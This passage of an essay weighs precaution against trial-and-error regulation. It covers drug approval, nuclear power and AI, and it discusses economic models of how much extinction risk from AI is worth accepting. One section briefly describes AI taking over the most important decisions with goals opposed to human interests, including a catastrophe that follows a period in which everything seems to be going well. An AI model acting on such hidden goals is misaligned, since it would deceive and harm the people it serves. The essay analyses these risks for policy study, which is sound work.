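Capture can also make rules too weak. Boeing employees helped certify the 737 MAX on the FAA's behalf, and they accepted a description of its new software that reduced the scrutiny the software received. A reader persuaded by Stigler might reasonably want fewer regulators, or regulators more independent of the companies they supervise.

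### New drugs after 1962

*An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (Peltzman, 1973) is the best-known measurement of delay. Before 1962, a company could sell a new drug unless the FDA found within 180 days that the company had not shown it to be safe. Congress then required companies to prove that a drug was effective as well as safe, removed the time limit, and gave the FDA control over clinical trials. Companies introduced an average of 41.5 new chemical entities (drugs based on a formula nobody had sold before) a year from 1951 to 1962, and 16.1 a year from 1963 to 1970.

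To estimate what would have happened without the new law, Peltzman built a statistical model that predicted the number of new drugs from prescriptions sold, spending on doctors and the stock of drugs already available. He fitted it to data from 1948 to 1962. For later years, the model predicted about 41 new drugs a year. The actual number was lower by an average of 25, and Peltzman attributed the whole gap to the law. He also compared the United States with Britain. The number of new drugs reaching the American market was 1.13 times the British number in 1960–61, but only 0.52 times from 1966 to 1971.

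Fewer new drugs would have been welcome if all the missing ones were useless, so Peltzman estimated how much patients valued new drugs and how much they had wasted on ineffective ones before the law. He concluded that the lost benefits greatly exceeded the savings, and that the law hurt consumers about as much as a 5 to 10 percent tax on drug purchases.

Later work weakened this conclusion without overturning it. Peltzman's model rests on 15 annual observations and cannot separate the law's effect from that of other changes in the early 1960s, such as greater caution after the sedative thalidomide caused severe birth defects in Europe. Economists who compared the United States and Britain later in the 1970s found that new drugs per dollar of research had fallen about sixfold in the United States and about threefold in Britain, which had not passed a comparable law. If American output per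 dollar would have fallen threefold anyway, as Britain's did, the law roughly doubled the cost of a new drug (6 ÷ 3 = 2), which is a large effect but much smaller than Peltzman's estimate.

Peltzman's estimate of waste also looks low. The FDA reviewed drugs it had approved before 1962 and by 1984 had judged 1,051 of 3,443 products ineffective. Doctors had been prescribing many of these for decades, so their choices were a poor measure of a drug's worth. Peltzman also deliberately left drug safety out of the 1973 paper. Thalidomide doesn't count strongly for either side, because the FDA had kept it off the American market under the older law.

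Other researchers tried to count the patients harmed by the delay. According to the Cato Institute's *Rx More Regulation or Better Therapies*, the FDA approved no new drug for high blood pressure between 1963 and 1973, while new ones continued to reach British patients. The pharmacologist William Wardell estimated that practolol, a heart drug available in Britain, could save 10,000 American lives a year. He was right that this type of drug could save lives, and a related one did after the FDA approved it for heart-attack survivors in 1981. But practolol itself turned out to damage some patients' eyes and abdomens, and its maker withdrew it from general use in the mid-1970s.

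### The regulator's incentives

Drug approval also gives the clearest example of lopsided incentives, because regulators are blamed more for approving a harmful drug than for delaying a useful one. Patients injured by an approved drug can be identified and may sue, whereas those who die waiting for a drug may never learn that it existed. In 1974 the head of the FDA, Alexander Schmidt, said he could find no case of a congressional committee investigating the agency for failing to approve a drug, while hearings criticising its approvals were too frequent to count.

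These incentives can change. People with AIDS in the 1980s knew exactly which drugs they were waiting for, and their protests helped to persuade the FDA to allow earlier access. In 1992 Congress let the agency charge drug companies fees to pay for more reviewers, and in return the agency was expected to meet target deadlines. The economist Tomas Philipson and colleagues estimated in 2008 that the faster reviews had saved between 140,000 and 310,000 years of life, and that at most 56,000 years had been lost to drugs later withdrawn as unsafe. But Daniel Carpenter and colleagues found in the same year that drugs approved just before a deadline were more likely to have safety problems later.

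Casey Mulligan's *Peltzman Revisited* (2021) found very large net benefits from the fast approval of Covid-19 vaccines. The trials still had tens of thousands of participants, so officials saved time mainly by running steps in parallel and starting manufacturing early.

The best level of caution probably varies between diseases. To get a drug approved, a company usually has to show that a useless drug would have had at most a 2.5 percent chance of producing trial results as good. In 2019, Leah Isakov, Andrew Lo and Vahid Montazerhodjat calculated which threshold would do patients the least total harm, counting both mistaken approvals and mistaken rejections. For pancreatic cancer, which kills most patients quickly, the best threshold was between 23.9 and 27.8 percent. For prostate cancer it was between 1.2 and 1.5 percent, so the ordinary standard was slightly too lenient. Regulators may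 therefore be too cautious about drugs for quickly fatal diseases without being too cautious in general.

### Deaths avoided by nuclear power

Pushker Kharecha and James Hansen, climate scientists then at NASA and Columbia University, estimated in 2013 that nuclear power had prevented about 1.84 million deaths from air pollution between 1971 and 2009. They assumed that fossil fuels, mostly coal, would otherwise have generated the reactors' electricity, and multiplied that output by the deaths each fuel causes per unit of energy. They used rates of about 28.7 deaths per terawatt-hour for coal, 2.8 for gas and 0.07 for nuclear power. By the same method, they attributed roughly 4,900 deaths to nuclear power itself.

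A large reactor produces about 7.9 terawatt-hours a year. By these figures, a year's delay leads to around 225 deaths if coal replaces it and about 22 if gas does. The case against delay depends heavily on what people burn instead, and the death rates are uncertain by a factor of about four in either direction. Benjamin Sovacool and colleagues objected in a published comment that the fair comparison was with renewables and energy efficiency. That objection is reasonable for reactors planned today, but it applies less to 1975, when wind and solar power were tiny industries.

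By Kharecha and Hansen's estimate, nuclear power has prevented far more deaths than the Chernobyl disaster will cause. High estimates of the disaster's eventual death toll from cancer are around 60,000, about 3 percent of the number they think nuclear power prevented. But their calculation leaves out how a civil reactor programme can help a country develop nuclear weapons.

Their figure measures the benefit of the reactors already built, not the harm from restricting others. Germany's decision to close its reactors provides more direct evidence of that harm. Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschenes and Akshaya Jha used hourly power plant data to estimate which plants would have run if the reactors had stayed open. In a 2019 working paper, they found that the closures had led to about 1,100 additional deaths a year, mainly from the air pollution of the coal plants that replaced them. Peter Lang's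 2017 estimate is much larger, at up to 9.5 million deaths worldwide by 2015. However, he assumed that the rapid growth and falling costs of early reactors would have continued for decades, which few industries manage even without restrictions.

### Why reactors became expensive

The physicist Bernard Cohen argued in 1990 that stricter regulation had quadrupled the cost of an American nuclear plant, after adjusting for inflation. Regulators often changed requirements during construction, and builders had to tear out finished work. If Cohen was right, Americans burned much of their coal in the following decades because regulatory restraint had made nuclear plants so expensive.

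More detailed studies attribute less of the cost increase to regulation. Philip Eash-Gates and colleagues broke down American nuclear construction costs in a 2020 paper in *Joule*. "Soft" costs outside the standard reactor hardware, such as engineering services and supervision, accounted for over half of the rise between 1976 and 1987. The cost of the containment building more than doubled between 1976 and 2017, and safety regulation explained only part of this. Workers on recent projects installed materials far more slowly than the industry had expected. Some of the soft costs must have come from extra paperwork and inspections, so the study cannot fully separate the effects of bad regulation from those of bad management.

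Other countries also required safe reactors but built them for less than the United States did. Jessica Lovering, Arthur Yip and Ted Nordhaus found in 2016 that costs rose much less steeply in several countries and fell in South Korea, which built the same designs repeatedly. Critics replied that the study's figures excluded interest during construction, which is a serious omission for projects that take ten years. Demand also mattered, because electricity use grew more slowly after the 1973 oil crisis, and American utilities were already cancelling orders before the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979.

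In *Trial Without Error*, a letter written days after the Three Mile Island accident, Wildavsky (1979) denied that the accident refuted his argument for learning by trial and error. The aftermath mostly supports him. The reactor's core partly melted but its containment held, and researchers have found little or no effect on local health. The industry then set up an institute to share lessons between plants, and American reactors became safer and more reliable. But the containment building was there because engineers and regulators had anticipated a serious failure, and without it the industry would have learned from the accident only after far more harm.

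American policy has recently moved in Wildavsky's direction. An executive order of May 2025 required the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to decide on new reactors within 18 months and to consider the benefits of nuclear power as well as its dangers. The order set deadlines of February 2026 for proposed rules and November for final ones. In December 2025, the commission's staff finished their safety review of a new type of reactor in Wyoming in about 18 months, instead of the 27 originally planned.

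Faster licensing may not make reactors much cheaper. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission licensed two reactors at the Vogtle plant in Georgia in 2012, about four years after the application. Construction took until 2024, and the project's cost rose from about $14 billion to more than $30 billion. Regulators contributed to the later delays by reviewing design changes, but so did faulty parts, poor planning and the bankruptcy of the main contractor.

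The order also called for the commission to reconsider the linear no-threshold model, which assumes that any dose of radiation is harmful in proportion to its size. Suppose 100,000 people each receive one millisievert, less than most people receive from natural sources in a year. At a risk of 5 percent per sievert, the model predicts five deaths (100,000 × 0.001 × 0.05). If doses this low do no harm, there would be no deaths, and money spent preventing them would be wasted. Wildavsky criticised the same assumption in the regulation of chemicals. But a 2023 study in the *BMJ* of more than 300,000 nuclear workers found that cancer deaths rose with radiation even at low doses, so abandoning the model would be risky.

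The energy department has gone further with experimental reactors, which it can authorise without a commission licence. In January 2026, NPR reported that the department had cut hundreds of pages from its safety orders for these reactors and shared the new versions with companies before the public saw them. A mistake in the new orders would probably harm few people, because the reactors are small. The secrecy is harder to defend by Wildavsky's own reasoning, because outsiders cannot learn from a trial they know little about.

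### AI as a normal technology

An American Enterprise Institute essay applied Wildavsky's theory to SB 1047, a California AI safety bill that the governor vetoed in 2024. The essay criticised the bill for assuming that a government committee could choose the right safety measures in advance. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, made a fuller argument of this kind in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025).

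Narayanan and Kapoor use "normal" to mean comparable to electricity or the internet, so they expect AI to transform society. They distinguish between inventing a capability, building it into products and getting people to use it. Factories took decades to gain much from electricity because owners had to redesign buildings and retrain workers. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread slowly too, especially in work where mistakes are dangerous, because hospitals and banks have their own reasons for caution. That would give society time to find and correct errors.

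Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that a developer can make a model safe in isolation. A colleague and a fraudster may use identical words to ask a model for a polite email to a company's finance department. Email filters and staff who verify payments can catch the fraud whichever model wrote the message. They therefore prefer such defences, along with incident reporting, protection for whistleblowers and more technical expertise in government. They oppose restricting powerful models to a few companies, partly because the restriction would probably fail as computing gets cheaper, and partly because it would leave everyone dependent on the same few systems.

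In *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a reply published later in 2025, Scott Alexander and the AI Futures Project pointed out that individual professionals can start using a chatbot long before their employers approve one, so institutional caution may slow adoption less than it did for electric motors. They worry more about AI that speeds up AI research. The company that built such a system would be its first user, and the system's abilities could grow rapidly before any hospital or bank adopted it, so slow adoption elsewhere would provide little protection against a failure inside the company.

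In a joint article in the magazine *Asterisk* in November 2025, the two groups agreed on more than their titles suggest. They agreed that AI would remain a normal technology until someone built "strong" artificial general intelligence, and that such a system would not be normal if it arrived in the near future. They also agreed that governments should watch for a secret, rapid acceleration of AI research. So they differ mainly in their forecasts of whether and when strong artificial general intelligence will arrive. Whichever forecast is right, Narayanan and Kapoor's advice is sound for email fraud, because the victims and their banks can learn from each attempt.

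### When one error is final

Trial and error suits drugs and reactors because a single mistake harms a limited number of people, and everyone else can change course. Governments rewrote their drug laws after thalidomide injured roughly 10,000 babies, and Soviet engineers modified the other reactors of the same design after Chernobyl. The evidence from both industries shows that restraint can kill, sometimes on a large scale. But it does not show how trial and error performs when the first serious mistake might kill everyone, because it includes no such mistake.

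Drug testing is only partly an example of permissionless innovation. A company normally gives a new drug to a few dozen volunteers, then to hundreds of patients and then to thousands, and regulators can stop it at each stage. Errors stay small largely because the law requires small trials first. Nobody has found an equivalent for a technology that copies itself or works only at full scale.

Thierer does accept precaution in some extreme cases. The Technology Liberation Front's *Wendell Wallach on the Challenge of Engineering Better Technology Ethics* (2016) reproduces his test, under which precaution may make sense for harms that are highly probable, tangible, immediate, irreversible and catastrophic. The harm feared in 1942, that an atomic bomb might ignite the air, met most of these conditions but was not highly probable, so a strict reading of the test would have let the builders go ahead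 without calculating the risk. More's principle has a similar gap, since it considers restrictions only when a harm has "both significant probability and severity". Few people would call three in a million a significant probability, yet Compton reportedly would have stopped the bomb project if the risk had been any higher. Thierer admitted that he and others in his field had done a poor job of specifying when precaution is justified.

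Advocates of speed can reply that a death caused by a delayed medicine is also irreversible, and that faster progress may prevent other catastrophes, such as a natural pandemic. Both points are correct, but a society that loses people to delay can still notice the harm and change its policy. Extinction would leave no one to change the policy or benefit from the technology.

Wildavsky himself accepted this limit ten years before *Searching for Safety*. In *The Prophylactic Presidency*, Wildavsky and Weiner (1978) wrote that if the slightest error could spread through a whole system and cause catastrophe, people would need to anticipate the difficulties "from which we could not recover". Someone would have to recognise a technology with this risk before its first trial, which takes foresight that Wildavsky thought people usually lack.

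## How much catastrophic risk growth could be worth

Suppose someone recognises such a technology before its first trial, and even knows the probability that it will kill everyone. People would still have to decide how large a benefit, if any, could justify that risk. Economists approach this by measuring survival and prosperity on the same scale. Their answers depend heavily on how they set up the scale and whose survival and prosperity they include.

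### The limit for a single gamble

US agencies that write safety rules typically value preventing one death at about $10 million. For a 40-year-old with 40 years left, that comes to $250,000 a year. In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), the Stanford economist Charles Jones compares this with average American consumption of about $40,000 a year and values a year of life at roughly six times a year's consumption.

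In this model, today's consumption is 1, death has a utility of 0, and a year of life at today's consumption has a utility of 6. A new technology would multiply everyone's consumption by g if it worked, but it has a probability δ of killing everyone.

If utility is logarithmic, a year at consumption c has a utility of 6 + ln c, and every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of utility. The technology is worth adopting when (1 − δ)(6 + ln g) is greater than 6, or equivalently when δ is below ln g / (6 + ln g). For a tenfold rise in consumption, the limit is 2.30/8.30, or about 0.28. For a thousandfold rise, it is 6.91/12.91, or about 0.54, so a planner with this utility function would accept more than a 50% chance of extinction.

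Economists measure how quickly extra consumption loses its value with *relative risk aversion*, which is 1 for logarithmic utility. If it is 2, the utility of a year becomes 7 − 1/c, which also equals 6 at today's consumption. A tenfold rise in consumption brings utility to 6.9 and the limit on δ to 0.9/6.9, or about 0.13. A thousandfold rise brings utility to 6.999 and the limit to about 0.14.

The second limit barely changes because utility can never exceed 7. The tenfold rise already covers nine-tenths of the gap between 6 and 7, so multiplying consumption by another hundred adds only 0.099. Even infinite consumption would not justify a risk above one in seven. Logarithmic utility has no ceiling, so a large enough gain in consumption can justify any risk short of certain extinction. Jones finds that implication unappealing, and much of the economic literature assumes a risk aversion above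 1.

The $10 million figure comes mostly from choices about small risks, such as the extra pay that workers accept for slightly more dangerous jobs. Extending it to a one-in-seven chance of extinction depends entirely on the assumed shape of the utility function, which nobody can check against behaviour for risks that large.

### When to stop, and what longer lives are worth

Jones also considers a technology that society can use for as long as it likes. In his example, each year of using advanced AI raises consumption by 10 percent and carries a 1 percent chance of extinction. At today's consumption, a year of life is worth six times a year's consumption, so the risk is equivalent to losing 6 percent of a year's consumption and the first year is worth it. But life becomes more valuable as people get richer, and society should stop when a year of life is worth ten times a year's consumption.

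With logarithmic utility, that happens only after 40 years, when consumption has risen 55-fold and the accumulated chance of extinction is about one in three. With a risk aversion of 2, a year of life is worth 7c − 1 times consumption, where c is consumption relative to today's level. This multiple reaches 10 when c is 1.57, after four and a half years and a 4 percent chance of extinction. If the annual risk is 2 percent rather than 1, the cost starts at 12 percent and society should never begin, under either utility function. Jones says he made up both risk figures to illustrate the trade-off.

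The same formula gives a different answer for poorer people. Someone who consumes half the American average, with a risk aversion of 2, values a year of life at 2.5 years of their own consumption, compared with 6 for the average American. For that person, a 2 percent risk is equivalent to losing 5 percent of consumption, which is less than the 10 percent gain, so they would want to start using the technology while the average American would refuse. Both would face the same chance of extinction, whichever of them made the decision.

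In a richer version of the model, society makes a single decision. If it refuses AI, consumption keeps growing at 2 percent a year and 1 percent of people die each year. If it accepts, it runs a one-time risk of extinction in return for faster growth, and perhaps for medical advances that halve the death rate. The highest risks worth taking are:

| Relative risk aversion | 10 percent growth | Infinite consumption | 10 percent growth and half the death rate | Infinite consumption and half the death rate |
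|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35.0% | 93.4% | 57.2% | 95.1% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29.0% | 30.4% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% | 26.9% |

For infinite consumption and a risk aversion of 2, the limit is 7.1 percent, half the one in seven from the simpler example. It is lower because people who refuse the gamble will still become richer through ordinary growth, so they give up less by refusing.

Longer lives matter so much because they add years, and the ceiling limits only how good each year can be. Jones discounts future years by 1 percent a year on top of the 1 percent death rate, so a constant yearly utility u has a total value of u/0.02, or 50u. Halving the death rate raises this to u/0.015, or about 67u. That increase alone would justify a risk of up to 25 percent, even if nobody became richer.

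In a later paper, Jones cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers whose median estimate of the existential risk was 5 or 10 percent, depending on the question. With a risk aversion of 2, both figures are above the 4.9 percent limit for 10 percent growth alone and far below the 29 percent limit with longer lives. The case for taking the risk therefore depends mainly on medical advances, and it would be much weaker if less dangerous AI, built for medical research, could provide most of the same treatments.

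Jones's *The AI Dilemma* leaves out the option of waiting while safety research lowers the risk. Tom Houlden added this option in an extension of the paper and, after correcting an error in his original code, found that some pause was optimal in certain cases. Considering only whether to use a technology now or never can therefore make a large gamble look better than it is.

### How much to spend on safety

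Society can also pay to make a technology safer. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, assumes that companies will develop advanced AI anyway and asks how much of national income should go towards reducing its danger. He starts from the Covid-19 pandemic, when Americans faced a mortality risk of about 0.3 percent and gave up nearly 4 percent of GDP. Many experts think the risk from AI is at least as large, though Jones doesn't claim that 4 percent was the right amount to give up.

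At $10 million per life, avoiding a 1 percent risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than a year's GDP per head. How much society should actually spend depends on what the money achieves. In Jones's model, the best share of GDP, s, satisfies

s/(1 − s) = η × δ × V,

where η is the percentage fall in risk from spending 1 percent more, δ is the remaining risk, and V is the value of a person's remaining life in years of consumption. With cautious values of 0.01 for η, 0.01 for δ and 180 for V, the right-hand side is 0.018, so society should spend about 1.8 percent of GDP.

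His full model gives a much larger figure. It assumes a 1 percent risk of extinction ten years from now, and that spending can remove at most half of that risk. Spending a full year's GDP would remove half of the avoidable part. Under these assumptions, society should spend 15.8 percent of GDP every year for the decade, which would lower the risk to 0.67 percent. Halving the assumed value of life lowers the best level of spending to 8.3 percent of GDP a year.

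Jones then ran 10 million simulations with different values for the uncertain inputs. The best amount to spend on reducing the risk averaged 8.1 percent of GDP, and it was at least 1 percent in about two-thirds of the simulations. But in a third of them it was zero, because the risk was small or spending did little to reduce it. In his main case, the best amount falls to zero if spending is one-fifth as effective or if the initial risk is lowered to 0.1 percent.

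Effectiveness is the hardest input to defend, because nobody has measured how much extinction risk a billion dollars of safety research removes. Jones nevertheless told Stanford GSB (2026) that the right amount is "way bigger than anything we’re spending now". His model supports that claim as probably true, but it doesn't show which projects to fund or whether researchers could usefully spend 15.8 percent of GDP, which is more than many countries spend on health care.

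The companies building AI have too little reason to spend this much, because safety is a public good. Jones raises the possibility of taxing AI chips to pay for safety research. A tax like that would also be a mild form of institutional restraint, since it would make large models more expensive to train.

*The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2026) provides a partial check on Jones. ("P(doom)" is shorthand in the field for the probability that AI causes human extinction.) The paper considers AI that does every economically valuable task better than people and takes over the most important decisions. If the AI's goals match human interests, the economy grows about as fast as computing hardware, which has historically grown 20 to 30 percent a year. If they don't, humans may go extinct immediately, or much later, after a period in which everything seems to be going well.

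Growiec and Prettner find that a planner acting for humanity would pay heavily to reduce even a small risk of extinction. If the risk cannot be eliminated, the planner may prefer not to build the technology at all. This preference reverses only if utility has no ceiling, and even then the planner would pay a great deal for safety. Their results therefore do not depend on Jones's growth rate or on an immediate catastrophe. But they share his assumption that utility has a ceiling, so their agreement with him is not independent evidence for the most important part of the argument.

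### Whether faster growth can lower the risk

Jones's comparison assumes that refusing AI carries no risk of extinction. Trammell and Aschenbrenner reject that assumption because dangerous technologies already exist. In the newest version of *Existential Risk and Growth*, they argue that growth can lower the total risk by bringing forward technical solutions and by making societies rich enough to want more safety. Economists call it a Kuznets curve when danger first rises with income and then falls, as air pollution has done in many countries.

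Trammell and Aschenbrenner model how this could happen in the 2024 version of their paper. Let A be the level of technology, which is also the most society could consume, and let x be the fraction of that maximum that society allows itself to consume. A lower x might represent a ban on a dangerous production method or money diverted to detecting pandemics. The hazard rate rises with both A and x. While people are poor, they set x at 1 and accept the danger, because they need the consumption. As they become richer, they need each extra unit less and have more to lose.

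For example, suppose the hazard is proportional to A × x², risk aversion is 2, and society places a fixed value on surviving. Lowering x slightly reduces utility in proportion to 1/(Ax²) and the hazard in proportion to Ax. The best choice of x balances these two effects, which makes x³ proportional to 1/A². If technology becomes eight times as advanced, x falls to a quarter of its previous level. Consumption still doubles (8 × 1/4), and the hazard halves (8 × 1/16). If society had left x unchanged, the hazard would have risen eightfold.

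Faster growth then makes the safer years come sooner. In this example, the hazard falls by about 1 percent a year if technology improves by 3 percent a year. Starting from 0.1 percent a year, the hazard adds up to 0.001/0.01 = 0.1 over all future time, which gives a probability of catastrophe of about 10 percent. If technology improves by 6 percent a year, the total halves, and the probability is about 5 percent. If growth stops, the hazard never falls and catastrophe eventually becomes almost certain.

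This is an argument against slowing growth in general, but it relies on heavy institutional restraint. The rich society in the example consumes only a quarter of what it could if x had stayed the same, and someone must have the power to enforce that limit. Readers who take the paper as a case for leaving builders alone overlook the restraint that makes the future safe.

The result also fails if people don't want safety strongly enough. With logarithmic utility, society in the example would lower x only enough to cancel the added danger, so the hazard would stay constant no matter how rich people became. People may also want safety but be unable to choose it. In a 2019 discussion of *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, an earlier draft of the paper, Carl Shulman objected that fear of conquest can lead countries to spend on dangerous technology however rich they are. Wealth does little to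 solve that problem, because their rivals may be getting richer too.

The argument can also fail if growth speeds up the dangers without speeding up the protections. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give an example in which the hazard is the level of technology multiplied by a safety factor that shrinks as 1/(1 + t)², where t is time. If technology grows as the square root of 1 + t, the total hazard over all time is finite, so humanity may survive. If technology grows as (1 + t) to the power of 1.5, the total is infinite and humanity cannot survive.

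Trammell and Aschenbrenner's main result therefore concerns a balanced acceleration, in which everything that affects the hazard speeds up together, and doesn't cover speeding up AI alone. They accept that supporting vaccines while discouraging tools for engineering pathogens may reduce pandemic risk more than changing the pace of all research would.

When haste adds to the transition risk, the safest growth rate may be finite, but according to the passage that 2PM quotes, it remains positive as long as there is any state risk. A positive rate can still be very slow. Suppose that staying at the present level of technology carries a hazard of 0.1 percent a year, and that moving to the next level over n years adds a hazard of 10/n percent. Taking ten years gives a total of 2 percent (1 + 1), while taking either one year or a century gives about 10 percent.

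If natural causes were the only danger in waiting, the best pace would be slower still. Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite an estimate that natural causes such as asteroids have less than a 1 in 870,000 chance of ending humanity in any year. At that rate, society in the example should take about 300 years to complete the step. The case for speed depends on the danger from existing technologies, such as nuclear weapons and engineered diseases, which nobody knows precisely.

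### Whose lives count

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom (2026) considers when to develop superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. He takes a *person-affecting* view, which here means that he counts benefits and harms only to people who exist now. These people will otherwise die of old age or disease, and he thinks developing superintelligence is more like "risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise prove fatal" than Russian roulette.

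Bostrom's simplest model compares the life expectancy of people alive today with and without superintelligence. On his assumptions, launching it would increase their life expectancy even if the chance of catastrophe were as high as about 97 percent. For instance, if people have 40 years left without superintelligence and 1,400 years with it if catastrophe is avoided, the limit is 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97 percent. Bostrom does not conclude that such a risk is acceptable. A few people would get most of the years, and the thousandth extra year may be worth less to a person than the first. If the value of a remaining life rose only with the square root of its length, the limit would fall to about 83 percent.

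Bostrom therefore adds those considerations, along with discounting and progress in safety research, and still often finds high risks worth accepting. Giving extra weight to people who are worse off shortens the best delay further, presumably because the sick and the old have the least time to wait. In many cases he recommends developing the capability quickly, then pausing briefly before using it fully. The abstract on Marginal Revolution's *Optimal timing for superintelligence* (2026) describes this as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". That order makes sense if researchers learn most about safety once they have the nearly finished system to study. Bostrom also warns that a badly designed pause could do more harm than good.

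In his 2003 article "Astronomical Waste", Bostrom took into account everyone who might ever live. If humanity spread through space, its descendants could vastly outnumber people today, so every year of delay would lose an enormous number of possible lives. Extinction would lose far more, because galaxies last for billions of years and a delay of a few decades would use up almost none of that time, while extinction would lose all of it. Bostrom calculated that lowering the risk of extinction by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than 10 million years.

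The two views can give opposite answers about the same delay. Suppose launching superintelligence now has a 20 percent chance of killing everyone, ten years of safety research would lower it to 15 percent, and 1 percent of people die each year in the meantime. Success gives everyone still alive another 1,400 years:

- **People alive now.** Launching today gives them an average of 1,120 years (0.8 × 1,400). Waiting gives them about 9.5 years each during the delay, and then a 90 percent chance of still being alive for a launch with an 85 percent chance of success. That comes to about 1,086 years, so they should not wait.
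- **Everyone who might ever live.** If civilisation could last a billion years, ten years of delay loses one part in 100 million of its future. Waiting raises its chance of having that future from 80 to 85 percent, so it should wait.

If we count only the interests of people alive now, the research would have to lower the risk to about 12 percent before the delay was worthwhile. If we count everyone who might ever live, a reduction of about a millionth of a percentage point would be enough. Between these thresholds, people who agree about every fact can still disagree about whether to delay, because they count different people's interests.

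Counting future people doesn't always favour caution, though. When Jones gives the future much more weight and sets risk aversion at 2, the highest acceptable risk falls to 3.1 percent if AI brings infinite consumption but doesn't lengthen lives. If AI also halves the death rate, the limit rises to 91.2 percent, because every later generation would live longer too. This differs from the conclusion of "Astronomical Waste" because a society that refuses AI in Jones's model gives up the longer lives forever, whereas a society that only delays can still have them later. A permanent ban and a ten-year moratorium therefore need separate justifications, even for someone who cares only about the distant future.

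Bostrom says in a note with *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that he left out the perspective of minimising existential risk, and that other factors matter for deciding what would be best overall. In a discussion of the paper on the forum LessWrong, one reader predicted that people would quote it as a general argument for acceleration anyway. A reply, apparently from Bostrom, said that he would not endorse the person-affecting view all things considered, but that it might be part of a more plausible view.

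In *Full speed ahead*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström calls AI accelerationism "abhorrent" in present circumstances. He is 58 and fears that an AI catastrophe could kill him before he turns 65, so his objection concerns people alive now as well as later generations. Even within the person-affecting view, some people would gain more from speed than others. A healthy 20-year-old can wait ten years for a safer launch at little risk, while many 85-year-olds would not live to see it.

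Governments usually give little weight to people not yet born, and less to living foreigners than to their own citizens. Shulman and Thornley argue in *Longtermism's Limited Role* that democratic governments can't base their policy on the interests of all future people, because that would require extreme sacrifices from the present generation. They also argue that ordinary cost-benefit analysis already implies that governments should spend much more on preventing catastrophes. A little concern for future people justifies spending even more, but not unlimited sacrifices. When Jones includes just one future generation, as large as today's population, his estimate of the best level of spending on AI safety rises from 15.8 to 29.5 percent of GDP.

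## When waiting teaches more than trying

Most of Jones's calculations start from a known probability of disaster. Usually nobody knows that probability, but a society can look for better evidence before it commits to a technology. *Learning by waiting* means finding out what the technology does over time without scaling it up, for example through laboratory tests or better theory. *Learning by doing* means finding out by building and using more of it. Waiting postpones the benefits, while doing can cause the harm that people were trying to predict.

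### Collingridge's dilemma

Collingridge described the problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). His best-known statement of it, quoted in Edge's *What Is Your Favorite Deep, Elegant, or Beautiful Explanation?* (2012), begins, "When change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen". Once the need is obvious, change is slow and expensive.

*Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology* (Croy, 1996) retells Collingridge's example of the car. In 1908 it would have been easy to change how people designed and used cars, but nobody could predict their eventual effects on the air or on social life. Those effects are now obvious, but so many other technologies depend on cars that changing cars means changing those technologies too. Leaded petrol, another of Collingridge's examples, fits this pattern less well, because experts had warned about it before most of the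 harm occurred.

The dilemma arises because people learn mostly by doing. *Social Control of Technological Risks* explains that a technology's effects become clear only as people deploy it, scale it up and build it into social and economic life. If time alone revealed these effects, a society could delay using a new technology until it understood the dangers, and would lose only the benefits of earlier use.

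Collingridge thought prediction was hopeless, so he recommended decisions whose mistakes people can discover quickly and correct without much difficulty or expense. Genus and Stirling, in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, describe several related strategies of his, such as keeping a range of technical options available and preferring many small units to a few very large ones. A town can replace ten small generators one at a time if their design is faulty, but it may have to keep a single huge plant despite its faults.

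Croy objects that this flexibility costs money, and that someone must decide how much to buy. In 1908 nobody had the foresight or the instruments to monitor pollution from cars, so nobody could have compared the price of monitoring with its benefits. Collingridge's remedy therefore needs some of the foresight that he says people lack. But Croy also thinks people are seldom completely ignorant of a technology's effects. In 1990 people could predict the effects of an electric car much better than people in 1908 could predict those of a petrol car. If people can make even rough predictions, they can estimate what keeping a choice open is worth.

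### What a year of delay is worth

Suppose a technology yields 10 if it is safe and −100 if it is not, and has a 5 percent chance of being unsafe. Building it now has an expected value of 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 100 = 4.5. Delaying a year cuts the gain to 9 and leaves the possible loss at 100.

Let p be the probability that people would discover the danger during the year if there is one, in which case nobody builds. Waiting is then worth 0.95 × 9 − 0.05 × (1 − p) × 100 = 3.55 + 5p, which is more than the 4.5 from building now only if p is above 0.19. Waiting is worth 6.05 if p is 0.5, but only 3.55 if nobody would learn anything, so in that case it would be a mistake even though the technology might be dangerous.

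The threshold depends heavily on how likely the technology is to be unsafe. If that chance were 1 percent, the year of waiting would be worthwhile only if it had a more than 99 percent chance of exposing a danger if one existed. In the even-chance case, the benefits lost to false alarms would cancel the advantage of waiting if tests wrongly condemned a safe technology more than about 18 percent of the time.

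The example also assumes that nobody can undo the harm. Suppose the builder would always notice trouble and withdraw the technology after losing only 10. Building now would then be worth 9.0 (9.5 − 0.5), while even a year of perfect testing would be worth 8.55. When people can reverse a mistake before it does much harm, trying the technology may be the best test available.

### Learning as time passes

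Acemoglu and Lensman (2023), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, apply this reasoning to a whole economy. Each sector can keep an old technology or switch to a new one that improves faster but may turn out to have disastrous uses. If it does, the disaster arrives at an unpredictable time, after which the technology does more harm than good in every sector that uses it. Some sectors cannot switch back. Schools, for instance, might be unable to get rid of AI chatbots even after they had clearly harmed learning.

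Each year without a disaster lowers the probability that one will ever happen. In Acemoglu and Lensman's numerical example, that probability starts at 20 percent, and a disaster, if one happens, takes 20 years to arrive on average. After 20 years without a disaster, the probability has fallen to about 8 percent, and after 40 years to about 3 percent.

A planner acting for society should let a sector switch once the yearly gain exceeds the expected loss. That loss is the chance of a disaster that year, multiplied by the chance that the sector cannot switch back and by everything it would then lose in the future. Sectors with little potential for damage pass this test early and more dangerous ones have to wait, so adoption is gradual. If every sector switched at once, a disaster would leave many of them unable to switch back, and nobody could use what they would have learned by waiting.

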